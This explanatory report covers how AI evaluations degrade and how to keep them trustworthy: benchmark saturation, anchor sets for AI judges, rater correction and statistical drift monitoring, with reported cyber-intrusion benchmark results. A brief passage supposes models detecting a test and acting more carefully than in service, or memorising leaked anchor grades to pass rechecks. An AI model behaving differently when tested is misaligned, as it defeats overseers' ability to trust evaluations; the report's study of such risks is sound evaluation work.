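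OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that discusses OpenAI's figures, the same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The test needed rebuilding because the original no longer distinguished between models.

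Contamination may explain some of the 61-point gap, since people had had more time to publish explanations of the older vulnerabilities, but the newer ones may also be harder to exploit. A model whose training ended before either set became public would help separate the two explanations, because it could not have read about any of them. In another three months, the refreshed test's vulnerabilities will no longer be recent either. Anyone who follows ExploitBench scores over time has to know which version each score came from, much as NIST's customers had to know which lumen their certificate used.

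Test items for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, can also break. Suppose a task is to repair a program that draws charts. The test installs the latest version of a charting package, and the package's developers rename a function. Correct repairs then fail, and the agent appears to have become worse at programming. Websites cause similar failures when they add a login page or move a button. Keeping a frozen copy of the package or site prevents this, although the copy gradually becomes less like the software that people use.

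El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a failed task may reflect an ambiguous instruction or faulty test software instead of a lack of ability. In one example, the instructions leave out a file path that the grader later expects. That fault was present from the start, whereas the broken charting task worked at first. An evaluator can find faults that develop later by periodically rerunning a stored correct solution. If the solution used to pass and now fails, the agent did not cause the failure.

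Mistakes in the answer key stay the same but matter more as scores rise. Suppose that the key has a wrong answer for 30 items out of 1,000, and that systems almost never give that wrong answer. A system that is right on 60% of the questions will fail about 418 items, and 18 of those failures will be correct answers marked wrong. A system that is right on 98% will fail about 49 items, and 29 of those failures will be correct answers marked wrong. These account for 4% of the first system's failures and 60% of the second's.

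A perfect system would score 97% on this test. If a system scored 99%, it would most likely have memorised some of the wrong answers from a leaked key. An evaluator looking at the score alone would probably take it for the best result so far.

### When the suite runs out of range

Above a certain brightness, a light detector saturates, and its reading no longer rises in proportion to the light. A test suite saturates when the systems being tested get nearly everything right, because a better system then has little room to score higher. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark.

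Early machine-learning benchmarks stayed useful for years, but El Filali and Bedar say that benchmarks now stay useful for only months. They cite Ofir Press, who created a widely used programming benchmark and advises that the best current systems should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test. By that standard, a test on which the best system already scores 80% is too easy to be useful when it is released.

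Even very hard tests can soon stop being useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test whether models can break into them. One, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to compromise. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then spent five months on a much harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute's chief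 executive said staff had expected the network to last much longer.

The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had the models' safeguards against misuse switched off and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, Zero Energy can still distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models, but not the newer ones from each other by success rate.

Other measurements from the same runs can still distinguish the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Time and cost have no 100% ceiling, though they also depend on how fast the provider runs a model and what it charges, so they don't measure skill alone. At the low end of the range, counting completed steps also helps distinguish models. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If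 only full solutions counted, Opus 4.6 would score zero, the same as a model that never got past the first step.

A test with several levels of difficulty can stay in range for longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges on real software and hardware:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
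| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models scored zero on the Elite challenges, which are still too hard to show a difference between them, so one model may be closer to solving them than the other. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the designers' difficulty levels may not match how hard the challenges are for models.

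Recalibration cannot fix a saturated test suite, because adjusting the scores cannot recover differences between systems that the suite did not measure. The evaluator needs a new suite with harder items, and needs to run some of the same systems on both suites to link the old scores to the new ones.

### Changes that come in steps

The German filter radiometers drifted steadily enough for their owners to predict the next year's change. AI judges often give much the same results within a version, then change abruptly with the next. Between February and September 2026, the four updates of Claude Opus in Guo's sample changed the share of accepted papers by −36, +8, −37 and −5 points. The average, a fall of about 18 points per update, would have been a poor forecast for any of them.

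An evaluator therefore cannot use a yearly drift rate to decide how often to recheck, as a laboratory can with a steadily ageing meter. Five of the eleven updates that Guo compared changed the share by 12 points or less, and the other six changed it by 25 to 71 points, so a run of small changes does not mean the next will be small.

Evaluators have an advantage over a laboratory whose filter suddenly changes, because most sudden changes in an AI evaluation coincide with an event they can record, such as a new model version, an edited prompt or an updated package. An evaluator who keeps a dated log of these events knows when to look for a change, except when the provider alters a model without saying so.

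Some changes are more gradual. Websites slowly change after a test is written, and discussions of a benchmark accumulate online over months. But those discussions raise a model's scores all at once, when its developer trains a new version on the newer data.

### Systems that recognise a test

An AI model's output depends on the text it has processed, so a model may respond differently to a test item it recognises than to a similar item in ordinary use. A lamp, by contrast, gives off the same light whether or not a photometer is pointing at it.

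Guo found signs of this when testing models on papers whose acceptance decisions were already public. Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept all 11 of the decided papers that it reported recognising, when the expected number was 5. Removing authors' names does not solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5, given only the titles of decided papers from the previous year's conference, named a first author in 27 cases and was right every time. A study that used such papers to test AI models' reviewing ability would partly measure their memory.

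The 11 acceptances are a small sample, and memory may not explain all of them. Opus 4.6 also classed as familiar papers that first appeared months after its release, which could not have been in its training data. Perhaps it tends to class good papers as familiar, in which case their quality could explain both the claimed recognition and the votes to accept. Guo avoided most of this difficulty in the main experiment by using papers that were still under review, because their decisions had not yet been made and so could not have been in any model's training data.

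These figures concern memory of particular items. A model might also detect a test from the style of the prompt, even if it has never seen the question, and then behave more carefully than it would with a customer. New questions would not prevent that, so the evaluator would have to make the test look like ordinary use, or compare how the model behaves in the test and in service.

A judge that recognizes the anchor cases can also pass a recheck despite having drifted. Suppose an anchor set leaks, and the judge's next version learns the correct grades from its training data. Like the aged sensor that still read its reference lamp correctly, the new version could pass the check by reproducing those grades perfectly, while grading fresh answers more harshly than before.

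## Choosing fixed reference cases for an AI evaluation

An anchor set lets an evaluator have the same answers regraded whenever the judge may have changed. For a customer-service chatbot, it might contain 200 stored answers, each graded pass or fail by a panel of staff. How much an evaluator can learn from the set depends mostly on which answers it includes and where their grades come from.

### What to include

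A random sample of recent answers is a good start because it shows how the judge performs on average, but it will contain few examples of anything unusual. If one answer in ten deals with a long complaint, a sample of 200 will have about 20 such answers, and the judge could get much worse at grading them without changing the total much. The ageing light sensor passed its check on a single reddish lamp for the same reason. To avoid this, the evaluator can list the kinds of answer the judge grades, such as refusals, long answers and answers in each language, and collect a minimum number of each.

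Each kind of reference case should include bad answers as well as good ones, because a judge that has begun to pass everything would get full marks on a set that contained only good answers.

Answers near the pass mark are especially useful, for a reason that comes from educational testing. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, the probability P of a correct answer follows from:

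log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = θ − b

θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. For a judge, θ can stand for the quality of an answer, b for the judge's strictness and P for the chance of a pass. Suppose a new version of the judge is slightly stricter, so that b rises by 0.2. An answer that had a 50% chance of passing now has a 45% chance, while one that had a 95% chance still has 94%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) relies on the same property to choose questions for AI systems, since a question gives the most information when its difficulty is close to the system's ability.

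Too many borderline answers in the anchor set would exaggerate the effect of a new version on everyday verdicts. Suppose the new version reverses 20% of the verdicts on borderline answers and 2% of the rest. If half the anchors are borderline, 11% of the verdicts on the set will change. If only a tenth of everyday answers are borderline, 3.8% of everyday verdicts will change. The evaluator can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of everyday answers.

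### How many cases

Suppose the judge agrees with the panel on 85% of 200 cases. If the cases are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200) = 0.049

The judge's agreement on all answers of this sort is therefore probably between 80% and 90%. The margin is much wider for small groups within the set, at 10 points for 50 cases and 16 points for the 20 complaints. Halving a margin takes four times as many cases.

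Changes are easier to measure than levels, provided that the judge regrades the same cases. Suppose that after an update, 12 verdicts (6%) that used to match the panel's no longer do, and 4 (2%) have changed the other way. Agreement has fallen by 4 points, and the standard error of that change is:

√((0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04²) ÷ 200) = 0.020

Regrading the same 200 cases gives a standard error of 2.0 points for the difference between the two versions' scores. If the evaluator had used a different random sample of 200 for each version, with agreement near 85% in both, the standard error would be √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200), or 3.6 points. Part of the difference between the scores would then come from one sample containing harder cases. Each sample would need about 650 cases to reduce the standard error to 2.0 points.

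Even with regrading, 200 cases are too few to establish whether a fall of 4 points is real. If each of the 16 changed verdicts had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. Regrading also doesn't narrow the 5-point margin on the judge's overall level of agreement.

### Anchors in pairwise comparisons

"Anchor" has a second meaning in AI evaluation. In many benchmarks, the judge chooses the better of two answers instead of grading each one. There are 231 possible pairings among 22 models, so benchmarks often save money by comparing every model with the same opponent, known as the anchor. This anchor is a model whose answers have no correct grade. It helps rank the other models, whereas an anchor set shows whether the judge has changed.

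In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of anchor, the opponent that every other model is compared with, matters. Five open-weight judges compared every pair of 22 models on their answers to 750 requests, a third of them for creative writing, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The researchers then worked out the ranking that each model would have produced as the only anchor. They compared these rankings with the one from all the pairs, and with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

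Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Depending on the judge, tau was 0.13 to 0.19 higher for the best anchor than for the worst when compared with the all-pairs ranking, and 0.18 to 0.31 higher when compared with the human ranking. With 22 models, a gap of 0.19 means that the worst anchor's ranking has about 22 more of the 231 pairs in the wrong order.

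The best and worst judges differed by 0.18 in how well their all-pairs rankings matched the human ranking, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. The comparison is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because they tried 22 anchors but only five judges, and the best and worst of a larger group tend to be further apart.

The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those requests gave no information about how the others ranked. A request helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor. This happened on average for 45% of requests with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor.

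These percentages affect how large a benchmark has to be. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the requests that separate them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, an evaluator needs 617 such requests. That means 1,012 requests in total with o3 Mini and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750.

The same reasoning applies to fixed reference cases. A case that strict and lenient judges all pass will rarely show that a judge has become stricter. Before settling on a set, an evaluator could try candidate cases on a few judges and make sure that some divide them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that, for their kind of anchor, a small trial with ten requests and three models predicted fairly well which anchors would be informative.

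Their other main recommendation is to move to a stronger anchor as models improve, because a model is middling only relative to the models under test. This does not apply to a set for checking the judge, which has to stay the same.

### Keeping the cases private and the grades fixed

The anchors have to stay out of the judge's training data, or a later version may have memorised the grades. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes how secure exam programmes publish the exam's framework, its specifications and the evidence for its validity, but not the questions in use or the answer keys. An evaluator could likewise publish how many anchors there are of each kind and how well the labellers agreed.

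When a judge runs on its provider's computers, every recheck sends the cases there. The evaluator doesn't have to send the correct grades with them, and can hold some cases in reserve, as NIST once did with its primary lamps. If a new version of the judge improves on the cases in regular use but not on the reserved ones, the regular cases have probably leaked.

The grades should not change between rechecks either. If the panel reconsiders 6 of the 200 grades and the evaluator overwrites the old ones, the judge's agreement with the panel could move by 3 points even though the judge has not changed. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping the old grades, adding the new ones with a date, and recalculating earlier results under the new grades. The recalculation requires the judge's earlier verdicts, so those have to be kept too.

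### Commutability

A reference case can have the right grade and still mislead if the judge responds to it differently than to ordinary answers. The problem is well known in medical laboratories. Braga and Panteghini (2019), in *Commutability of reference and control materials*, trace the word "commutability" to Fasce and colleagues, who in 1973 defined an enzyme preparation as commutable if its results varied between test methods in the same way as those for the same enzyme in human serum.

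Reference samples often fail this requirement because of how they are made. According to *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment materials*, producers pool patients' samples, add substances to them or freeze-dry them to get enough material that keeps well. This processing may change the response of one test but not another. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* examined control samples for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks. The processing led to errors from −83% to 944%, while pools of ordinary human serum behaved normally in every test.

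A reference sample that is not commutable can make a traceability chain worthless. Braga and Panteghini describe a study of sixteen commercial tests for a thyroid-related hormone, all claimed to be traceable to the same World Health Organization standard. Their results for 40 patients' samples still varied by 35%, because the standard was not commutable. By contrast, *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* reports that recalibrating tests for a protein in the blood on a commutable reference cut the variation between them from 1.6–8.1 mg/L to 0.5–2.0 mg/L.

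For an AI judge, the equivalent of freeze-drying is editing. An evaluator may shorten the stored answers, correct their spelling, or ask staff to write some bad answers because real ones are hard to find. Suppose the chatbot's real mistakes are fluent and confident, but the invented ones are clumsy. A new version of the judge that overrates fluent writing would pass many of the real mistakes and still fail the invented ones. Its results on the anchors would not reveal the problem, even though every grade in the set was correct. The safest anchors are real answers, edited as little as possible.

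An evaluator can test for this as medical laboratories do. Under the older guidelines, a laboratory measures about 20 patients' samples and the reference sample by two methods, and draws a line through the patients' results. The reference sample passes if its result falls within the range where 95% of further patients' results should lie. Braga and Panteghini point out that noisier results widen this range, which makes the test easier to pass. Under newer recommendations, the laboratory compares the difference between the two methods on the reference sample with their average difference on patients' samples, and sets the largest acceptable gap in advance.

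For an anchor set, the two methods could be the panel and the judge. Suppose the panel passes 70% of a batch of everyday answers and the judge passes 75%, while both pass 60% of the anchors. The judge seems to be 5 points too lenient on everyday answers but not on the anchors. If each group has 200 answers and the panel and judge disagree on 15% of them, the margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 7.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Showing that the judge's leniency differs by less than 5 points between anchors and everyday answers would take about 460 of each, even if it didn't differ at all.

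Laboratories have the same difficulty. In *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) tested three reference materials for metals in blood, using samples from 42 patients and six samples of each material. Most of the results were inconclusive. For most metals, they would have needed about 20 samples of each material, and for lead in one material, more than 80,000. They accepted a wider limit after calculating that the extra uncertainty would be tolerable.

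Linsinger and colleagues also stress that commutability depends on the particular pair of methods as well as the reference sample. An anchor set that suits one judge may therefore not suit its successor, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison after a major change of judge.

### What the grades rest on

The candela is defined by a fixed physical quantity, so a laboratory with a good enough radiometer can work from it without relying on anyone's judgment. The grades in an anchor set have a weaker basis, though some are much better supported than others.

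| Basis of the grade | What decides it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or execution | A proof checker or test program accepts the answer | The formal statement or the tests may not match the question |
| Expert consensus | Specialists apply agreed instructions | The specialists may share a mistake, or may not really agree |
| Crowd ratings | Many people's scores, averaged | Some raters are careless, harsh or lenient |
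| Agreement among AI models | Several models prefer the same answer | The models may share the judge's faults |

Proof and execution come closest to the candela because anyone can rerun the check and get the same result, but they cover only some kinds of answer. *DualEval* (2026) combines fixed benchmark questions that have right or wrong answers with open-ended questions scored by a model trained on more than five million human preferences. An anchor set could include both kinds, but good results on the questions with right or wrong answers would not show that the judge can still recognise a tactful reply to a complaint.

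Experts can disagree widely. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that three examiners gave the same Thai bar exam essay 1, 7 and 8 marks because they differed over a point the regulations do not address. The average is 5.3, which is not close to any of their marks, yet three AI judges gave 5.5 to 6. An evaluator who chose the judge closest to the average would reject any judge that agreed with the examiner who gave 1 mark, even though the regulations do not rule out that examiner's view.

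For this reason the evaluator should store every labeller's grade along with the consensus. A case like the Thai one is a poor test of whether a judge is right, but it can still reveal that the judge has changed. If the judge used to give a contested answer 6 and now gives it 3, the evaluator can notice the change without an agreed grade, just as a check lamp can be used without a certified brightness. The evaluator needs the agreed grades to tell whether the change was for the better.

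Crowd ratings cost less than expert ratings but are usually less reliable. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) states that the "gold standards" used in machine learning are often biased and almost always noisy. Agreement among AI models is the weakest basis for checking an AI judge. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Khan, 2026), five models ranked one another's answers, and the paper states that the results measure neither correctness nor human judgement.

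### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

If one person labels all the complaints and another all the refunds, a difference between the two groups of anchors may only mean that the first person is harsher. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, estimate such differences with an extended version of the Rasch model:

log(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

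Pₖ is the chance that a rater gives score k, θ is the quality of the AI system's output, δ is the strictness of the criterion, ρ is the severity of the rater, and τₖ is that rater's reluctance to go from score k−1 to score k. Suppose one rater is equally likely to give an answer a 4 or a 5. When choosing between those two scores, a rater who is one unit more severe but otherwise the same would give the 5 only 27% of the time. The τ terms also help identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale and so make good and bad answers look more alike.

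Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings from an OpenAI project, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI models. Raters who scored the same summary agreed only moderately. Agreement ranged from 0.31 to 0.50 across the four criteria, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This was partly because most raters gave many 7s, which left little variation in the scores for them to agree on.

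T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models, but after correction, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had received scores from an unusually severe rater who also kept to the middle of the scale.

The paper calls its study a proof of concept, and the new ranking should be treated with caution. Many summaries had only one rater. The model was also fitted separately for each source of summaries, because a version that included the source as a factor could not be estimated. Comparing the corrected averages therefore assumes that the separate scales match.

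The method also requires raters to grade some of the same answers. If two groups of raters have no answers in common, the data can't distinguish harsh raters from bad answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters for each answer, which means 600 to 1,000 grades for 200 anchors. The model measures each rater's severity only relative to the others, so if the whole panel is too lenient, the corrected grades will be too.

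### Renewing the set

Anchor sets eventually need replacing. Cases leak, or they mention products the company no longer sells, or the chatbot's style changes so much that the old answers no longer resemble new ones. If the evaluator replaced the whole set at once, they couldn't tell a change in the judge from a difference between the two sets, so they need to use both sets for a period.

Suppose the judge agrees with the panel on 85% of the old set and, in the same week, on 80% of the new one. The new cases are 5 points harder for this judge. If a later version of the judge agrees with the panel on 78% of the new set, agreement has fallen by 2 points, not the 7 points found by comparing 78% with the old set's 85%.

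Deprez, Johansen and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch*, give similar advice to producers of medical reference materials. They recommend starting before the old batch runs out, measuring the old and new batches in alternation, and including at least three patients' samples in case the old batch has changed. They also warn against comparing each batch only with the one before it, because small differences add up. If the panel became more generous with each new anchor set, by an amount too small to notice, the drift over five sets could be substantial.

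Random errors also accumulate. In the earlier example, a change measured on one set had a standard error of 2.0 points. Adding a similar change measured on a second set raises the standard error to 2.8 points, which is still below the 3.6 points for two sets with no overlap. After four sets it reaches 4.0 points, so the chain is no longer more precise than two sets with no overlap. Keeping 100 of the original cases in every later set would allow a direct comparison with the first version of the judge, with a standard error of about 2.8 points if verdicts changed at the same rates.

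Exam boards call this common-item linking. Students in different years take different exams that share some questions. If both years do equally well on the shared questions and the second year does worse on the rest, the second exam was probably harder. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that linking is easier in AI evaluation because every model can answer every question, which is rarely possible with people. Likewise, a judge can grade all of the old and new sets, as long as its provider still offers that version.

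Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, adapted a more elaborate form of linking, fixed parameter calibration, to benchmarks that grow over time. It works in four steps:

1. A large group of reference models answers a first set of questions, and an IRT model estimates the difficulty of each question and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.
2. The program sorts the questions into clusters with similar properties and keeps the most typical question from each as an anchor.
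3. When a new set of questions arrives, the program estimates their properties while holding those of the existing anchors fixed.
4. A new model answers only the anchors, and the program uses its answers to predict its score on everything.

The old values stay fixed because re-estimating everything would shift the scale, and earlier models' results would no longer be comparable with later ones. In tests on two collections of benchmarks, each with about 400 models, 100 anchors per benchmark predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. The predicted rankings correlated with the real ones at 0.94 on one collection and 0.98 on the other. Random samples of 100 questions did nearly as well, at 0.91 and 0.98, so the method's main advantage is that results stay comparable as the collection grows.

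When Habba and colleagues kept only the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, the predictions were much less accurate than with anchors spread over all the clusters. This result supports covering the whole range in a judge's anchor set too, even though borderline cases are individually the most sensitive.

Spreading the anchors does not help if new systems fall outside the range. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses this by generating new questions near the limit of such a system's ability and placing them on the existing difficulty scale.

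Both methods link questions for AI systems and would be harder to apply to judges. Habba and colleagues needed at least dozens of reference models, and about 100 on one of the collections, while most evaluators have used only a few judges. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test results the standard methods were designed for. With only a few judges, it is more practical to grade both sets in full during the overlap and keep some of the original cases.

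## Detecting a changed judge in service and timing the rechecks

Suppose a company has an AI judge grade its chatbot's answers every day, and the average grade falls from 0.80 to 0.72 in a month. Either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become harsher, and the company cannot tell which from the average alone. It may withdraw a good update if it wrongly blames the chatbot, and blaming the judge by mistake would leave customers with the worse answers.

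An anchor set helps because a change in the chatbot cannot affect stored answers that people have already graded. If the judge now grades those lower too, the judge has changed. The company still has to decide how often the judge should regrade the anchors and how large a difference counts as a change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method that does this continuously while the judge is in use.

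### Betting that the judge has changed

Li mixes the anchors into the judge's ordinary work. For every five chatbot answers, for example, the judge also grades one anchor picked at random. All grades run from 0 to 1, and a program turns the difference between the judge's grade and the human one into a gap, g:

g = (judge's grade − human grade + 1) ÷ 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the people agree, and a smaller gap means the judge was harsher. Before monitoring starts, the judge grades the whole anchor set, and the average gap becomes the baseline, q₀. A judge that starts out a little harsh therefore sets off no alarm as long as it stays equally harsh.

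The program then bets imaginary money that the judge has become harsher. It starts with a stake of 1, and after each anchor it multiplies the stake by:

e = 1 + λ(q₀ − g)

λ is the size of the bet. The program chooses it from the results of earlier anchors, before the next grade comes in, and keeps it small enough that the stake can never become negative. If the judge has not changed, g is equal to q₀ on average, so the program can expect neither to gain nor to lose. If the judge has become harsher, g tends to fall below q₀ and the stake tends to grow. In a second game, the program bets on a more lenient judge by using (g − q₀) instead. One sentence in Li's paper gives these two directions the other way round, but they follow from the formula.

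Here are four anchors with a baseline of 0.5 and a bet of 1:

| Human grade | Judge's grade | Gap | Stake on "harsher" | Stake on "more lenient" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.266 | 0.766 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.107 | 0.861 |

A judge may grade each answer on several criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and each criterion has its own pair of games. The alarm goes off when any stake reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria and α is the false alarm probability the company will accept. With five criteria and an α of 0.1, there are ten games and the threshold is 100.

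The threshold comes from Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939. In a fair game, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1 in 100, so with ten games the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. Markov's inequality limits the chance of a large value at one chosen moment, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as extending that limit to all moments at once. The company can therefore check the stakes after every anchor, for as long as it likes, without raising the 10% limit. The reason, according to *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026), is that no choice of when to quit can make a fair game favourable. Statisticians call this kind of running stake an e-process.

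### How many anchors an alarm takes

Li tested the method with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, using HelpSteer2, a public set of AI answers that people have graded on five criteria, and a second set of summaries. Li simulated each run from stored grades as a stream of 1,200 answers, with any change to the judge coming after the 300th. There were two real changes, a new prompt and a new model, and one artificial change, a drop of 0.25 in the judge's grades. Li repeated the main experiments 60 times with different random draws.

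In one experiment, a new prompt required the judge to give the top grade only to flawless work and to choose the lower grade when unsure between two. Helpfulness grades on HelpSteer2 fell by 0.152 on average, the most of any criterion. The gap fell by half that, 0.076, because the formula divides by two. With a bet of 1 and no random variation, the stake would grow by 7.6% with each anchor and pass 100 after 63 anchors (1.076⁶³ ≈ 101). At one anchor for every five answers, that would take 315 answers, compared with a median of 370 in Li's runs.

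The two figures are close partly by coincidence. With a baseline of 0.5 the program can bet as much as 2, and without random variation the alarm would take only 33 anchors, or 165 answers. But the gap varies a lot between anchors, and the program needs time to learn how much to bet, so the alarm took more than twice as long.

In another experiment, Li replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. Grades rose on four of the five criteria, by 0.072 at most, so the gap rose by no more than 0.036. Even with a bet of 2 and no random variation, raising an alarm would take 67 anchors. Only 900 answers remained after the change, so a schedule of one anchor for every 20 answers provided 45 anchors, too few to raise one.

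| Size of anchor set | Frequency | Anchors graded after the change | Alarms, HelpSteer2 | Alarms, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 per 20 answers | 45 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 1 per 8 answers | about 112 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 1 per 5 answers | 180 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Li changed the size of the set and the frequency together, so these results don't show the effect of each separately. The arithmetic suggests that frequency matters more, since the stake grows with each grading and the program can reuse the same anchor. The figure of 60 out of 60 is also slightly too high, as Li elsewhere gives the detection rate for the same experiment as 97%, apparently because two of the alarms came before the judge changed.

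### Why repeated ordinary tests fail

Li compared the method with what the paper calls the industry default, a z-test on the most recent anchors, repeated whenever a new anchor comes in. A z-test compares an average with its expected value, and Li set it to give a false alarm 5% of the time. It gave at least one false alarm on 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams in which nothing changed. In 16 of the 60 runs where the judge did change, the test gave an alarm before the change.

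A 5% risk of a false alarm is acceptable for a single test, but the risk grows with repeated testing. With 27 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. Each of Li's streams contained 240 anchors, enough for far more than 27 tests, although successive tests shared most of their data.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes small changes harder to detect. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, an older method that adds up small deviations until they pass a limit. Li set the limit using 60 extra unchanged streams. The test gave false alarms in 8% of unchanged streams, but it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on the summaries. It detected the artificial fall of 0.25 every time. A company that worries only about large changes could therefore use an older method like this one, if it sets the limit to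 account for repeated testing.

### Blaming the judge or the chatbot

The company also monitors the grades of the chatbot's new answers, and a harsher judge will eventually set off this chatbot alarm too. Under Li's rule, the company blames the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the chatbot alarm or no more than W answers after it. If W answers pass after a chatbot alarm without an anchor alarm, the company blames the chatbot. Li calls W the guard window.

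Suppose the judge has become harsher, and the chatbot alarm goes off at answer 600 and the anchor alarm at answer 735. With a window of 50 answers, the company would wrongly blame the chatbot at answer 650. With a window of 150, it would still be waiting when the anchor alarm went off, and would correctly blame the judge.

The stricter prompt is the best test of this rule because it lowers the grades of both new answers and anchors. Li ran it 120 times on HelpSteer2. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 29 runs with a window of 50, but in only 10 with a window of 300, and was right in the other 110. On the summaries, the prompt lowered grades more, which made the anchor alarm faster, and the rule was right in all 120 runs with the wider window. The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash is a weaker test because it mostly raised grades, and the chatbot monitor only detects falls. The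 rule was therefore unlikely to attribute the change to the chatbot, regardless of the anchors' grades.

The chatbot had also become worse in half of the 120 runs, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs too. A company that got this verdict would know not to trust the judge, but would not know whether the chatbot had also become worse until it had dealt with the judge and checked again. When only the chatbot became worse on HelpSteer2, the method detected the change in 41 of 60 runs, missed it in 17 and attributed it to the judge in 2.

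Too few anchors can be worse than none, because the company gets a definite but wrong answer. With 50 anchors, one for every 20 answers, and the artificial fall of 0.25 in the judge's grades, the chatbot alarm came about 300 answers before the anchors could show that the judge had changed. The rule, with a window of 50, wrongly identified the chatbot as the cause in 98 of 120 runs.

A wider window adds almost nothing to the cost, but the company has to wait longer before it can attribute a change in scores to the chatbot. Collecting 300 graded answers takes about seven hours for a chatbot with 1,000 a day and six days for one with 50 a day. The anchors cost more. In Li's main set-up, a cheap judge graded every answer, and an expensive judge graded 30% of them plus the anchors. The total was about 64% of the cost of having the expensive judge grade everything, and the anchors accounted for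 20 of those 64 percentage points.

### Changes that the anchors miss

The method assumes that the human grades remain correct. Suppose the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and updates the grading prompt. The judge will then rightly fail an anchor that promises 30 days, but this may set off the anchor alarm because the human grade is out of date. Li recommends having people regrade the anchors from time to time and then setting a new baseline.

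Li also averages over all kinds of answer, which makes a change in one kind hard to detect. If a tenth of the anchors are about programming and the judge grades only those 0.15 lower, the average gap moves by 0.0075. Even with a bet of 2 and no random variation, the alarm would need about 310 anchors, or 1,550 answers, to go off. If the judge became harsher on long answers and equally more lenient on short ones, the average would not move at all, and the alarm might never go off. Separate games for long and short answers would solve this, but each would get fewer anchors and need a higher threshold.

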